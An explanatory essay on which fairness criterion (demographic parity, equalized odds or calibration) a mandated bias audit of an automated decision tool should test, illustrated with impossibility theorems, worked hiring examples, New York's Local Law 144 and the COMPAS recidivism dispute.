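# Which fairness criterion a mandated AI audit should test when the criteria conflict

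## The three criteria and what a mandated audit is

Employers, lenders, insurers and public agencies use automated decision tools to rank job applicants, approve or refuse loans, set insurance premiums, and choose which welfare claims to investigate. Many of these tools are statistical models trained on past cases, so they can repeat past discrimination in new decisions. Legislatures and regulators in the United States and Europe have therefore begun to require audits of these tools for bias against protected groups, which discrimination law defines by traits such as race or sex.

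"Bias" can mean several measurable things, and three criteria dominate the research on it. Demographic parity requires a tool to select each group at the same rate. Equalized odds requires equal error rates across groups. Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every group. A tool can pass one and fail another on the same data, so an instruction to "audit for bias" does not specify what the auditor should compute.

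### Who orders an audit, who performs it and what the auditor sees

A mandated audit tests an automated decision tool for group disparities because a law, regulator, court order or settlement requires it. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes New York City's Local Law 144 as the most developed audit mandate, and adds that such laws often leave the meaning of "audit" vague. The New York law, which took effect in July 2023, covers tools that employers use to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year.

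The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection set out the detailed requirements in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). An auditor is not independent if they helped to build, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or have a financial interest in either. The auditor normally uses historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, but the published summary must then explain where the test data came from. The employer posts this summary on the jobs pages of its website. For each sex and race category, and each combination of the two, the summary lists the number of applicants, the rate at which the tool selected them or scored them above the median, and how that rate compares with the rate of the highest-rated category.

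Other mandates look different. The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users, while the EU AI Act relies mostly on self-regulation by the makers and users of high-risk systems, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). The United States is currently moving away from mandates. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad algorithmic bias law with duties of notice, correction and human review, weeks before the old law would have taken effect. New York City's mandate survives, but the State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement of it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*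 (2026). Audits can also matter without a mandate. California's civil rights rules let an employer cite its own audit when it defends a discrimination claim, which some lawyers described to Bloomberg Government as a "backdoor mandate". An employer that audits to prepare a defence also has to pick a criterion.

Audits also differ in the auditor's relationship to the audited organisation. Researchers distinguish internal audits, audits by a contractor, and audits by outsiders such as journalists or academics. New York's rule doesn't fit neatly into these categories. In one of its worked examples, the employer asks the vendor for an audit, and the vendor gives the auditor applicant records from several employers. The auditor may meet the rule's definition of independence and still see only what the audited side supplies.

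That dependence limits what an audit can find. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting healthcare coverage, under three levels of access: aggregate statistics, individual records that include the model's outputs, and individual records without them. The auditor only had to estimate how far the groups differed, which is about as simple as auditing gets, yet common ways of stripping down or anonymising individual records could strongly increase the auditor's errors. *Access Denied* also notes that, without legal standards, the audited organisation mostly sets the terms of access. An auditor may not receive the outcome data needed to test a criterion that depends on whether the tool's predictions came true.

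Even detailed rules leave the auditor some discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses New York as its case study, finds that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. New York's rules do specify the quantity to calculate. Where a mandate does not, auditors are often unsure which fairness metric suits the context. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* lists this uncertainty as an obstacle, along with restricted data.

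### Testing a criterion and enforcing it

Testing a criterion means calculating a number for each group and reporting it, while enforcing it means changing the tool until the numbers match. Much of the argument about fairness metrics conflates the two, but the law often distinguishes them.

New York's Local Law 144 requires an audit of an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) but no specific action on the results. DCWP's *AEDT FAQ* states this in response to a question about whether an employer must stop using a tool whose audit seems to indicate a disparate impact. An employer could publish a very large disparity and comply fully with the law, although a rejected applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

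Developers can enforce a fairness criterion by altering the training data, adding the criterion as a constraint while the model learns, or leaving the model alone and adjusting its decisions afterwards. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out the last approach in detail. Their method takes any existing score and applies a different cut-off to each group, choosing randomly between cut-offs where no fixed pair would equalise the rates. A tester needs to know people's race or sex once, in the audit file, but an organisation using this method needs to know it for every applicant at the moment of decision. It must then treat applicants differently because of their race or sex, which discrimination law may forbid.

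So a criterion can be worth measuring even if it would be bad to impose. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey of responses to the problem, discusses a "diagnostic" role for fairness metrics, helping people detect egregious unfairness but not certifying that a tool is fair. Someone who takes that view could want every employer to publish its selection rates without wanting any employer to equalise them.

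A test also needs a tolerance, because groups in real data rarely have exactly equal rates. The four-fifths rule, a US federal guideline, treats a selection rate below 0.8 of the most selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. When a group is small, one applicant can move the ratio across that line. In a sample table that DCWP included in its rule, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, a rate 0.79 times that of white men, the most selected category. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The city lets auditors leave a category out of the ratio calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but they must justify the omission and still publish the category's numbers.

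### Labels, scores and the four possible results

All the criteria compare the same few ingredients. Take a tool that screens job applicants from two groups, A and B.

The target label, Y, is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here it might be whether a new hire gets a satisfactory review after one year, with Y = 1 if they do and Y = 0 if not. The label may differ from what the employer cares about, because a review records a manager's opinion and a manager can be prejudiced. Any flaw in Y affects every criterion that uses it.

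The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here the share of applicants who would succeed if hired. The score, S, is the model's output for each person, and a higher score means a higher predicted chance of success. The threshold is the cut-off score for the decision, D. The tool selects people who score above it (D = 1) and rejects the others (D = 0).

Once the decision and the outcome are both known, each person falls into one cell of a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix:

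| | Would succeed (Y = 1) | Would fail (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected (D = 1) | True positive | False positive |
| Rejected (D = 0) | False negative | True negative |

"Positive" means only that the tool selected the person, which can help or harm them depending on the setting. A false negative harms a job applicant, who wants to be selected, while a false positive harms a welfare claimant, whom a fraud model flags for investigation. Readers who assume that the same error does the harm in both settings can easily misidentify who is harmed.

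The columns of this table give two error measures. The true positive rate is the share selected among people who would succeed, and the false positive rate is the share selected among people who would fail. The rows give the positive predictive value, which is the share of selected people who succeed.

### The criteria defined

Demographic parity holds when the tool selects the same share of each group:

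P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Here G is the person's group, P means probability, and the vertical bar means "among people for whom". The criterion is also called statistical parity. It involves only decisions and groups, so an auditor can check it without knowing whether the decisions were good. Auditors often report it as an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. A ratio of 1 is perfect parity.

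Conditional demographic parity makes the same comparison among people who are alike on some stated legitimate factor, W, such as having the licence that a job requires:

P(D = 1 | W = w, G = A) = P(D = 1 | W = w, G = B), for every value w

The result depends largely on the choice of W. Suppose an employer requires a degree that the job does not need, and fewer people in one group have degrees. Comparing only graduates will hide the harm this requirement does to that group.

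Calibration concerns scores. It holds when people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

Chouldechova (2017) uses this form in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. A stricter form also requires the score to equal the frequency of the outcome, so about 15% of the people in each group who score 15% have the outcome. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have long accepted calibration as a standard, which they call freedom from predictive bias.

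Predictive parity concerns decisions. It holds when the same share of the selected people in each group has the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds reverses the direction of the question. Calibration and predictive parity start from the score or the decision and ask how people turned out. Equalized odds starts from how people turned out and asks how the tool had treated them. Hardt and colleagues introduced the term, and their definition requires the same selection rate in both groups among those who would succeed, and again among those who would fail:

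P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

This equalises true positive rates when y = 1 and false positive rates when y = 0. Chouldechova calls essentially the same condition error rate balance. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps only the y = 1 requirement, so people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in either group.

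A tool can have calibration without predictive parity, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two because they sound alike. Suppose a tool gives three scores, and 90%, 60% and 20% of the people with those scores succeed in both groups, so the tool is calibrated. The employer selects everyone with the top two scores. In Group A, 300 people at 90% and 300 at 60% are selected, so 450 of 600 succeed, or 75%. In Group B, 50 people at 90% and 150 at 60% are selected, so 135 of 200 succeed, or 67.5%. The tool therefore fails predictive parity despite being calibrated. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) explains that the success rate among selected people is an average over everyone above the threshold, so it depends on how a group's members are distributed above the threshold as well as on where the threshold is.

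Predictive parity can also hold when scores are miscalibrated. Suppose a tool selects everyone who scores 8 or 9, and the selected people in each group are split equally between the two scores. If 80% of the 9s and 60% of the 8s succeed in Group A, and 60% of the 9s and 80% of the 8s succeed in Group B, then 70% of selected people succeed in each group. Predictive parity holds, although the scores are badly miscalibrated. An auditor who receives only final decisions could not detect this. Chouldechova notes that a calibrated score also satisfies predictive parity when it has only two values and the tool selects everyone with the higher one.

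The criteria also differ in the data they need. Hardt and colleagues point out that any test in this family can be run from the joint distribution of prediction, outcome and group, without inspecting the model. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions and outcomes, that means eight counts, four for each group. But an employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done, and a lender does not see whether people it turned away would have repaid. Without those outcomes, an auditor can calculate selection rates for everyone and success rates among the people selected, but has to estimate the base rates and both error rates. The summaries that New York requires contain no outcomes, so a reader can use them to check demographic parity but none of the other criteria on this list.

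### One tool, two truthful verdicts

The following example assumes that everyone's outcome is known. Each group has 1,000 applicants, and the tool scores each applicant either high or low. In both groups, 70% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would succeed in the job. Group A has 600 high scorers and 400 low scorers, while Group B has 200 high scorers and 800 low scorers. The tool selects every high scorer and nobody else.

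| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 420 | 140 |
| False positives | 180 | 60 |
| False negatives | 80 | 160 |
| True negatives | 320 | 640 |
| Base rate | 500 of 1,000 = 50% | 300 of 1,000 = 30% |
| Selection rate | 600 of 1,000 = 60% | 200 of 1,000 = 20% |
| True positive rate | 420 of 500 = 84% | 140 of 300 = 47% |
| False positive rate | 180 of 500 = 36% | 60 of 700 = 9% |
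| Success among those selected | 420 of 600 = 70% | 140 of 200 = 70% |
| Success among those rejected | 80 of 400 = 20% | 160 of 800 = 20% |

One auditor tests calibration and predictive parity. Applicants from either group have a 70% chance of success if they score high and a 20% chance if they score low, and the employer applies the same cut-off to everyone. This auditor reports that the tool is fair, and can add that it makes the right decision slightly more often for Group B (780 times in 1,000) than for Group A (740).

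A second auditor tests demographic parity and equalized odds. The impact ratio is 20% divided by 60%, or 0.33, far below 0.8. Group B has fewer applicants who would succeed, but that explains only part of the gap. The tool selects 84% of Group A applicants who would do the job well, but only 47% of those in Group B. Among applicants who would fail, it selects 36% of those in Group A and 9% of those in Group B. This auditor reports that the tool is unfair.

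Both reports are true, and neither auditor miscalculated or hid a number. A third auditor could test conditional demographic parity with the score itself as the legitimate factor. The tool would pass perfectly, since it selects every high scorer and no low scorer in either group. That result is meaningful only if the score is a legitimate factor, which we can't determine from the table.

Which group has a complaint depends on the setting as well as the counts. If the table's labels changed so that "selected" meant flagged for a fraud investigation and "succeeds" meant that the person did commit fraud, every count would stay the same. Group A would now have the complaint, because investigators would call in 36% of its honest claimants, against 9% of Group B's.

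The employer cannot resolve this conflict with better engineering, because with base rates of 50% and 30% no useful tool can satisfy all three criteria at once. Whether the tool passes a mandated audit therefore depends on which criterion the legislature, the regulator or the auditor alone chooses.

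## Why the three criteria cannot all hold at once

One equation relates a group's base rate, its two error rates and the success rate among the people a tool selects. Chouldechova derived it for tools that predict reoffending, but it holds for any tool that makes yes-or-no decisions, including the hiring tool in the example above.

### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them would succeed and (1 − p)N would fail. Let TPR and FPR stand for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for the share of selected people who succeed. Then:

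True positives = TPR × pN

False positives = FPR × (1 − p)N

PPV also fixes the ratio of false positives to true positives, at (1 − PPV)/PPV. With a PPV of 70%, for instance, there are three false positives for every seven true positives. Dividing the second line by the first gives the same ratio, and N cancels:

(1 − PPV)/PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

Rearranging produces the identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

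In Group A, where p is 50% and PPV is 70%, the right-hand side is 1 × 3/7 × 84%, or 36%. In Group B, where p is 30%, it is 3/7 × 3/7 × 46.7%, or 8.6%. Both results match the false positive rates in the example.

If the tool keeps predictive parity, the middle term is the same for both groups, but p/(1 − p), the odds of success, is 1 in Group A and 3/7 in Group B. If the true positive rates were also equal, Group A's false positive rate would have to be 2.3 times Group B's, so equalized odds fails. Apart from useless tools that select nobody who would succeed, a tool can meet both criteria only if the base rates are equal or it makes no false positives, which makes the false positive rate zero in both groups.

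The conflict also arises when there are more than two scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a calibrated score with the same base rates, 50% and 30%, and varies the threshold. At every common threshold, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. If the employer lowers the threshold to 0.30 for Group B alone, both groups have a false positive rate of 26.9%, but they then face different thresholds.

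### The Kleinberg theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group, in the strict sense that a score of 70% means a 70% chance of the outcome.
- People who would succeed have the same average score in both groups.
- People who would fail have the same average score in both groups.

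The last two conditions apply the idea of equalized odds to scores rather than decisions. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. If 70% of the people who score 70% succeed, and likewise at every other score, then adding up all the scores in a group gives the number of people who succeed. A calibrated group's average score therefore equals its base rate, p. Let x be the average score of those who would fail and y the average score of those who would succeed. The group's average is a weighted mix of the two:

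(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently x = p(1 + x − y)

The other two conditions require the same x and y in both groups. But if p differs between the groups, x can equal p(1 + x − y) in both only when 1 + x − y is zero. That makes x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who would fail scores 0% and everyone who would succeed scores 100%.

The hiring tool's scores of 70% and 20% are calibrated, so they must violate at least one of the other two conditions. They violate both, because applicants who would succeed have an average score of 62% in Group A and 43% in Group B, while those who would fail average 38% in Group A and 24% in Group B.

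One exception, equal base rates, makes it possible to meet all three criteria, for example by giving everyone the same score. A particular tool may still fail to meet them, because it may have better information about one group. An auditor who finds equal base rates and unequal error rates therefore can't attribute the difference in error rates to the theorem. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, add that passing a finite checklist of criteria never certifies fairness, even with equal base rates, because the groups may still differ in some way that the list does not measure. The other exception, perfect prediction, would need data that settle every person's outcome in advance, which is unrealistic in hiring or lending.

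The theorem also holds regardless of how the scores are produced. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* points out that a human decision-maker faces the same limits, so replacing the tool with a manager would not remove the conflict.

### Where demographic parity comes in

Demographic parity conflicts with calibration because, as in the proof, a calibrated group's average score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates can't have the same average score. Selection decisions, however, can satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity. If the employer selected 200 high scorers from each group, both groups would have a selection rate of 20% and a success rate of 70%. The error rates would still differ, since the tool would select 28% of the Group A applicants who would succeed and 47% of those in Group B.

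Demographic parity and equalized odds are harder to combine. A group's selection rate, q, comes partly from those who would succeed and partly from those who would fail:

q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves:

q(A) − q(B) = [p(A) − p(B)] × (TPR − FPR)

Demographic parity makes the left side zero, so either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the tool is as likely to select someone who would fail as someone who would succeed, so it is no better than choosing at random.

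Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, turn this into a picture. Put the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. All the ways of selecting 40% of a group then lie on a downward-sloping line, and the slope depends on the base rate. In the hiring example the lines are:

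Group A: TPR = 0.80 − FPR

Group B: TPR = 1.33 − 2.33 × FPR

The two lines cross only where the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both 40%. That point is on the diagonal, where a tool does no better than a lottery. Any useful tool is above the diagonal, where the lines don't meet, so the two groups can't have the same pair of rates.

Bargh and colleagues give the example of a bank that preselects mortgage applications. A third of its experienced workers repay on time, against 10% of its young workers. A tool with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups selects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. The bank can bring both selection rates to 30% and keep both true positive rates at 70%, but the false positive rates then become 10% and 26%. In this case, demographic parity is therefore compatible with equal opportunity,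 the weaker version of equalized odds. Bargh and colleagues warn that an auditor without outcome data may find equal selection rates when error rates differ, or unequal selection rates when error rates are equal. They recommend that the auditor at least try to estimate whether base rates differ.

### Repairing the example

An employer can satisfy either criterion by setting a different threshold for each group, although discrimination law may forbid this. Because the example has only two scores, the employer has to choose at random among people with the same score to meet the criterion exactly.

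Repair (a) selects 40% of each group. In Group A that means 400 of the 600 high scorers. In Group B it means all 200 high scorers and 200 of the 800 low scorers.

Repair (b) equalises the odds. The employer selects about 397 of Group A's high scorers, all 200 of Group B's high scorers and one in six of Group B's low scorers.

| | (a) Equal selection rates | (b) Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, A and B | 400 and 400 | 397 and 333 |
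| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| True positive rate, A and B | 56% and 60% | 56% and 56% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 24% and 31% | 24% and 24% |
| Success among those selected, A and B | 70% and 45% | 70% and 50% |
| Correct decisions per 1,000, A and B | 660 and 660 | 659 and 700 |

Both repairs break predictive parity and make the tool less accurate. The original tool selected 800 people, of whom 560 would succeed. Repair (a) selects 800 too, but only 460 of them would succeed. This repair also reverses the error-rate gap, so Group B now has the higher true positive rate.

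Repair (b) passes a four-fifths test with an impact ratio of 0.84 without reaching demographic parity, because the test is only a loose check on parity. Whether a tool with equalized odds passes depends on the base rates and on how well the tool predicts. The mortgage tool with rates of 70% and 30% also satisfies equalized odds exactly, but it fails the test with an impact ratio of 0.78.

A calibrated score with one common cut-off can also produce repair (b). Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that decisions based on a calibrated score can have equal error rates. In the hiring example, the developer could give Group A's selected and rejected applicants scores of 70% and 37%, and Group B's scores of 50% and 20%. Those are the true success rates of the four sets of people, so the score is calibrated, and a single cut-off at 45% reproduces repair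 (b). The developer still treats the groups differently, but through the scores instead of the cut-offs. The Kleinberg theorem still holds, because the average scores of people who would succeed still differ between the groups.

### What approximation buys

Auditors rarely demand exact equality, so the practical question is how much disagreement the mathematics forces. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that nearly meeting their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but this leaves "nearly" without a convenient number. For demographic parity and equalized odds, Matsui Smola and Smola supply one:

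selection-rate gap + error-rate gap ≥ base-rate gap × |TPR − FPR|

The error-rate gap here is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and the bound holds using either group's TPR and FPR. Repair (b) meets this bound exactly, with selection rates that differ by 6.3 percentage points and equal error rates. For the original tool, the bound is 9.6 points, but its two gaps add up to 77. The impossibility results therefore account for only a small part of the original tool's gap, although an employer who cited them in its defense would be right that some gap is unavoidable. Reducing the gaps to the bound does lead to more wrong decisions, about eight more per 100 applicants in repair (b).

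Another approach is to keep calibration and relax equalized odds. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied calibrated scores that must equalise only one kind of error, or one weighted sum of the two. They measured errors with average scores, as in the Kleinberg theorem. Their method takes the group with the lower error and replaces the scores of randomly chosen members with that group's base rate. This keeps the score calibrated and raises the group's error to match the other's. If the original scores are the best available, no calibrated alternative has lower error. Equalising both kinds of error while keeping calibration still requires perfect prediction.

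The method doesn't always work. In the hiring example, people who would fail have an average score of 38% in Group A and 24% in Group B. Even if the employer discarded all its information about Group B and scored everyone in it at 30%, that group's average would rise only to 30%. Trying to equalise the other error fails in the same way.

Pleiss and colleagues found a mixed picture in real data:

- In an income dataset, they could equalise false negatives between women and men, but this widened the gap in false positives.
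- In a heart-disease dataset, matching a weighted sum of errors between middle-aged and older patients cost little, because the groups were already close.
- For COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, equalising false positives between Black and white defendants was infeasible.

They are themselves fairly critical of the method because it randomly makes predictions worse for members of one group without improving them for the other. They suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a relaxed version of both.

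*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) finds that the three criteria can often hold approximately. If false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV may each differ between groups by up to five percentage points, solutions exist for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points, and in some cases 20. The paper also tests five real datasets, covering 32 combinations of an outcome and a group trait such as sex or race. In 29 of these, all the tolerances could be met for at least one choice of how many people to select.

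This is good evidence that the three criteria can be approximately met together more often than the exact theorems suggest, but weaker evidence that a developer can build a tool that does so. The experiment searched for a suitable set of people with their outcomes already known, while a real tool has to find such a set from application forms or credit files. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find such a model, and say they are unsure how far their tolerances generalise. They also show that combining traits, such as race with sex, never narrows the largest base-rate gap and can widen it, which usually leaves fewer solutions. New York's audits report such combined categories.

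### When the conflict is too small to matter

An auditor can ignore the conflict when the gap it forces is smaller than the audit's tolerance. The identity makes that gap easy to estimate. In the table below, Group A stays as it is in repair (b), with a base rate of 50% and a success rate of 70% among those selected. Group B's base rate varies, and equalized odds holds exactly in every row.

| Group B's base rate | Success among those selected in B | Impact ratio |
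|---|---|---|
| 48% | 68% | 0.98 |
| 45% | 66% | 0.96 |
| 40% | 61% | 0.92 |
| 30% | 50% | 0.84 |
| 20% | 37% | 0.76 |

With a base-rate gap of two points, the tool comes within two points of predictive parity and very close to demographic parity. Most audits could not detect differences that small. For example, if the tool selects 300 people from a group and 70% succeed, the 95% margin of error on that success rate is about plus or minus five points. With a gap of 20 points, the conflict is obvious, and the auditor has to choose between the criteria.

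A small gap in percentage points can still matter when the outcome is rare, because the identity depends on the odds. Suppose 2% of one group and 1% of another commit fraud, and a tool flags half of the fraudsters and 5% of the honest people in each. About 17% of the people flagged in the first group are fraudsters, against 9% in the second, so a one-point difference in base rates nearly halves the share of flagged people who are fraudsters. Consistent with this pattern, Bell and colleagues found no solution for a Ukrainian language exam with base rates of 4% for girls and 11% for boys, but did find solutions for a commuting dataset in which racial groups differed by 21 points around a base rate near 50%.

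These calculations take the target label at face value, so a biased label can create a conflict or hide one.

Trying to close a small measured gap can widen it. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied group-specific thresholds to models in eight evaluations, including lending, healthcare and education. The thresholds reduced the disparity in 9 of the 14 cases where selection rates had differed by more than 20 points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 where they had differed by less than five. Four cases are too few to establish a cut-off, and Narla treats accepting gaps below 10 points as a common research convention, not a legal standard. The results are still a reason to check a small gap on fresh data before changing the tool.

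## COMPAS: error rates against predictive value

The impossibility proofs grew out of a dispute that began in 2016 over whether COMPAS risk scores were biased against Black defendants. Journalists compared error rates and concluded that the scores were biased, but the developer compared predictive values and concluded that they were not. Both used the same records from one Florida county, so they disagreed mostly because they chose different criteria.

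### What COMPAS predicts

Northpointe (now Equivant) developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) explains that a COMPAS report has a risk assessment and an assessment of needs such as housing and substance abuse treatment. The risk assessment draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview, and does not use race as an input. It gives separate scores from 1 to 10 for pretrial, general and violent recidivism (reoffending).

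The COMPAS scale compares a defendant with a reference group, so a score of 7 does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending. An auditor can therefore test only the weaker form of calibration, which requires that groups have equal reoffending rates at each score.

Broward County, Florida, mainly used COMPAS scores to decide whom to release before trial. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, and sentencing judges there also received the scores in presentence reports.

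### ProPublica's test

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, ran the test that made COMPAS famous, though no mandate required it. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, began with all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. The main error-rate analysis covered 7,214 of them.

ProPublica defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, the period Northpointe's guide gave for the score. It left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing a court date. It counted as "higher risk" everyone who scored 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk. According to the guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones.

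The table gives the results for Black and white defendants. The base rates, the shares flagged and the last row follow from ProPublica's published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged as higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
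| New arrest among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest among those not flagged | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica found that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have received a low score. ProPublica also reported the share of flagged defendants who were rearrested, 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, and described these rates as roughly the same. It treated the difference in error rates as the evidence of bias.

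### The replies from Northpointe and Flores

William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied for Northpointe later in 2016. According to Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, they defended COMPAS by looking at defendants labelled higher-risk and measuring how often the label turned out wrong. In ProPublica's table, 37% of Black defendants with that label had no new arrest, against 41% of white defendants, so by this measure the label was slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race, which was similar, at 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants on the same counts.

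A second reply came in September 2016 from two criminal justice researchers and an official of the federal courts' administrative office. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, applied the calibration standard from educational and psychological testing. They used ProPublica's file for 5,278 Black and white defendants and found these rates of new arrest:

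| COMPAS label | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Race added no significant predictive power to a regression that included the score, age and sex. The scores also ranked defendants about equally well within each racial group. Among Black defendants, a person picked at random from those with a new arrest would have a higher score than one picked from those without about 70% of the time. Among white defendants, the figure was about 69%.

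The violent-crime score looks less even by race. Among people it rated high risk, 47% of Black defendants and 38% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offence. Flores and colleagues again found no significant effect of race after including the score, but an auditor who compared only the three risk labels would have needed to explain the nine-point gap.

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the general and violent scales on people awaiting trial, when the scales were meant for people on probation or parole. Broward County was using them on people awaiting trial too, so this criticism applies at least as much to the county. Another objection was that ProPublica had reduced three risk levels to two by grouping medium-risk people with high-risk people.

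Their own reanalysis shows that the disparity remains even if the second objection is accepted. With ProPublica's cut-off, they found false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When they flagged only high scores, the rates fell to 14% and 5%, but the ratio between them grew from about two to about three. ProPublica had run the same check, with similar results.

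Both sides' calculations were correct. COMPAS came close to predictive parity and to calibration on general recidivism, but was far from equalized odds. It also failed demographic parity, because it flagged 59% of one group and 35% of the other.

### How much the base rates explain

Chouldechova's identity can be used to calculate how much of the false positive gap came from the base rates. The odds of a new arrest were 1.06 for Black defendants, whose base rate was 51%, and 0.65 for white defendants, whose base rate was 39%. If the tool had had the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for both groups, this difference in odds alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants 1.6 times that for white defendants.

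The actual ratio of Black to white false positive rates was 1.9. COMPAS flagged 72% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and 52% of the white ones, which raised the ratio. Flagged Black defendants were also slightly more likely than flagged white defendants to have a new arrest, which lowered it a little. Under predictive parity, the difference in base rates made a gap in at least one error rate unavoidable, but it did not require gaps of about 20 points in both.

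Three years later, Barenstein, an economist, discovered that these base rates were wrong. ProPublica collected criminal records up to 1 April 2016, so anyone scored after 1 April 2014 had less than two years of follow-up. ProPublica kept these people only if they had a new arrest, which left 998 people in the file who should not have been there. Without them, the overall two-year recidivism rate falls from 45% to 36%.

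The correction affects the two sides of the dispute very differently:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| New arrest among those flagged | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rate can't change, because it uses only people without a new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. False negative rates barely change, since the 998 had much the same mix of scores as the other people with new arrests. Predictive values drop because they depend directly on how many people with new arrests are in the file. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds despite its mistake. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues reused the data without noticing the problem, so the predictive values they published were too high. The correction also widens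 the gap in predictive value from about four points to about six.

For this reason, I think any audit that tests calibration or predictive parity should first check how people came to be in the dataset.

### What equal rates would have cost in Broward

Courts could have closed the gaps by using a different cut-off for each race, leaving aside whether that would be lawful. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated how much less violent crime detention would then prevent. They trained their own model on the Broward data, without race as an input, to predict a new arrest for a violent crime. They then assumed that the county detains 30% of defendants, and searched for the detention rule that prevents the most violent crime while meeting each fairness criterion.

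With one cut-off for everyone, the rule detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who had no new violent arrest, it detains 32% and 14%. The alternatives compare with that rule as follows:

| Requirement | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom the single cut-off would release |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
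| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The first requirement is demographic parity. The second is only half of equalized odds, because it requires equal false positive rates but not equal true positive rates. The third is conditional demographic parity.

These are relative increases, so 7% means 107 violent crimes where there would have been 100. They also depend on holding the detention rate at 30%. A county could instead detain more or fewer people, and part of the effect would then be a change in the number of people in jail. Corbett-Davies and colleagues count every violent crime equally and leave out long-term effects, such as detention's effect on a person's job or later behaviour.

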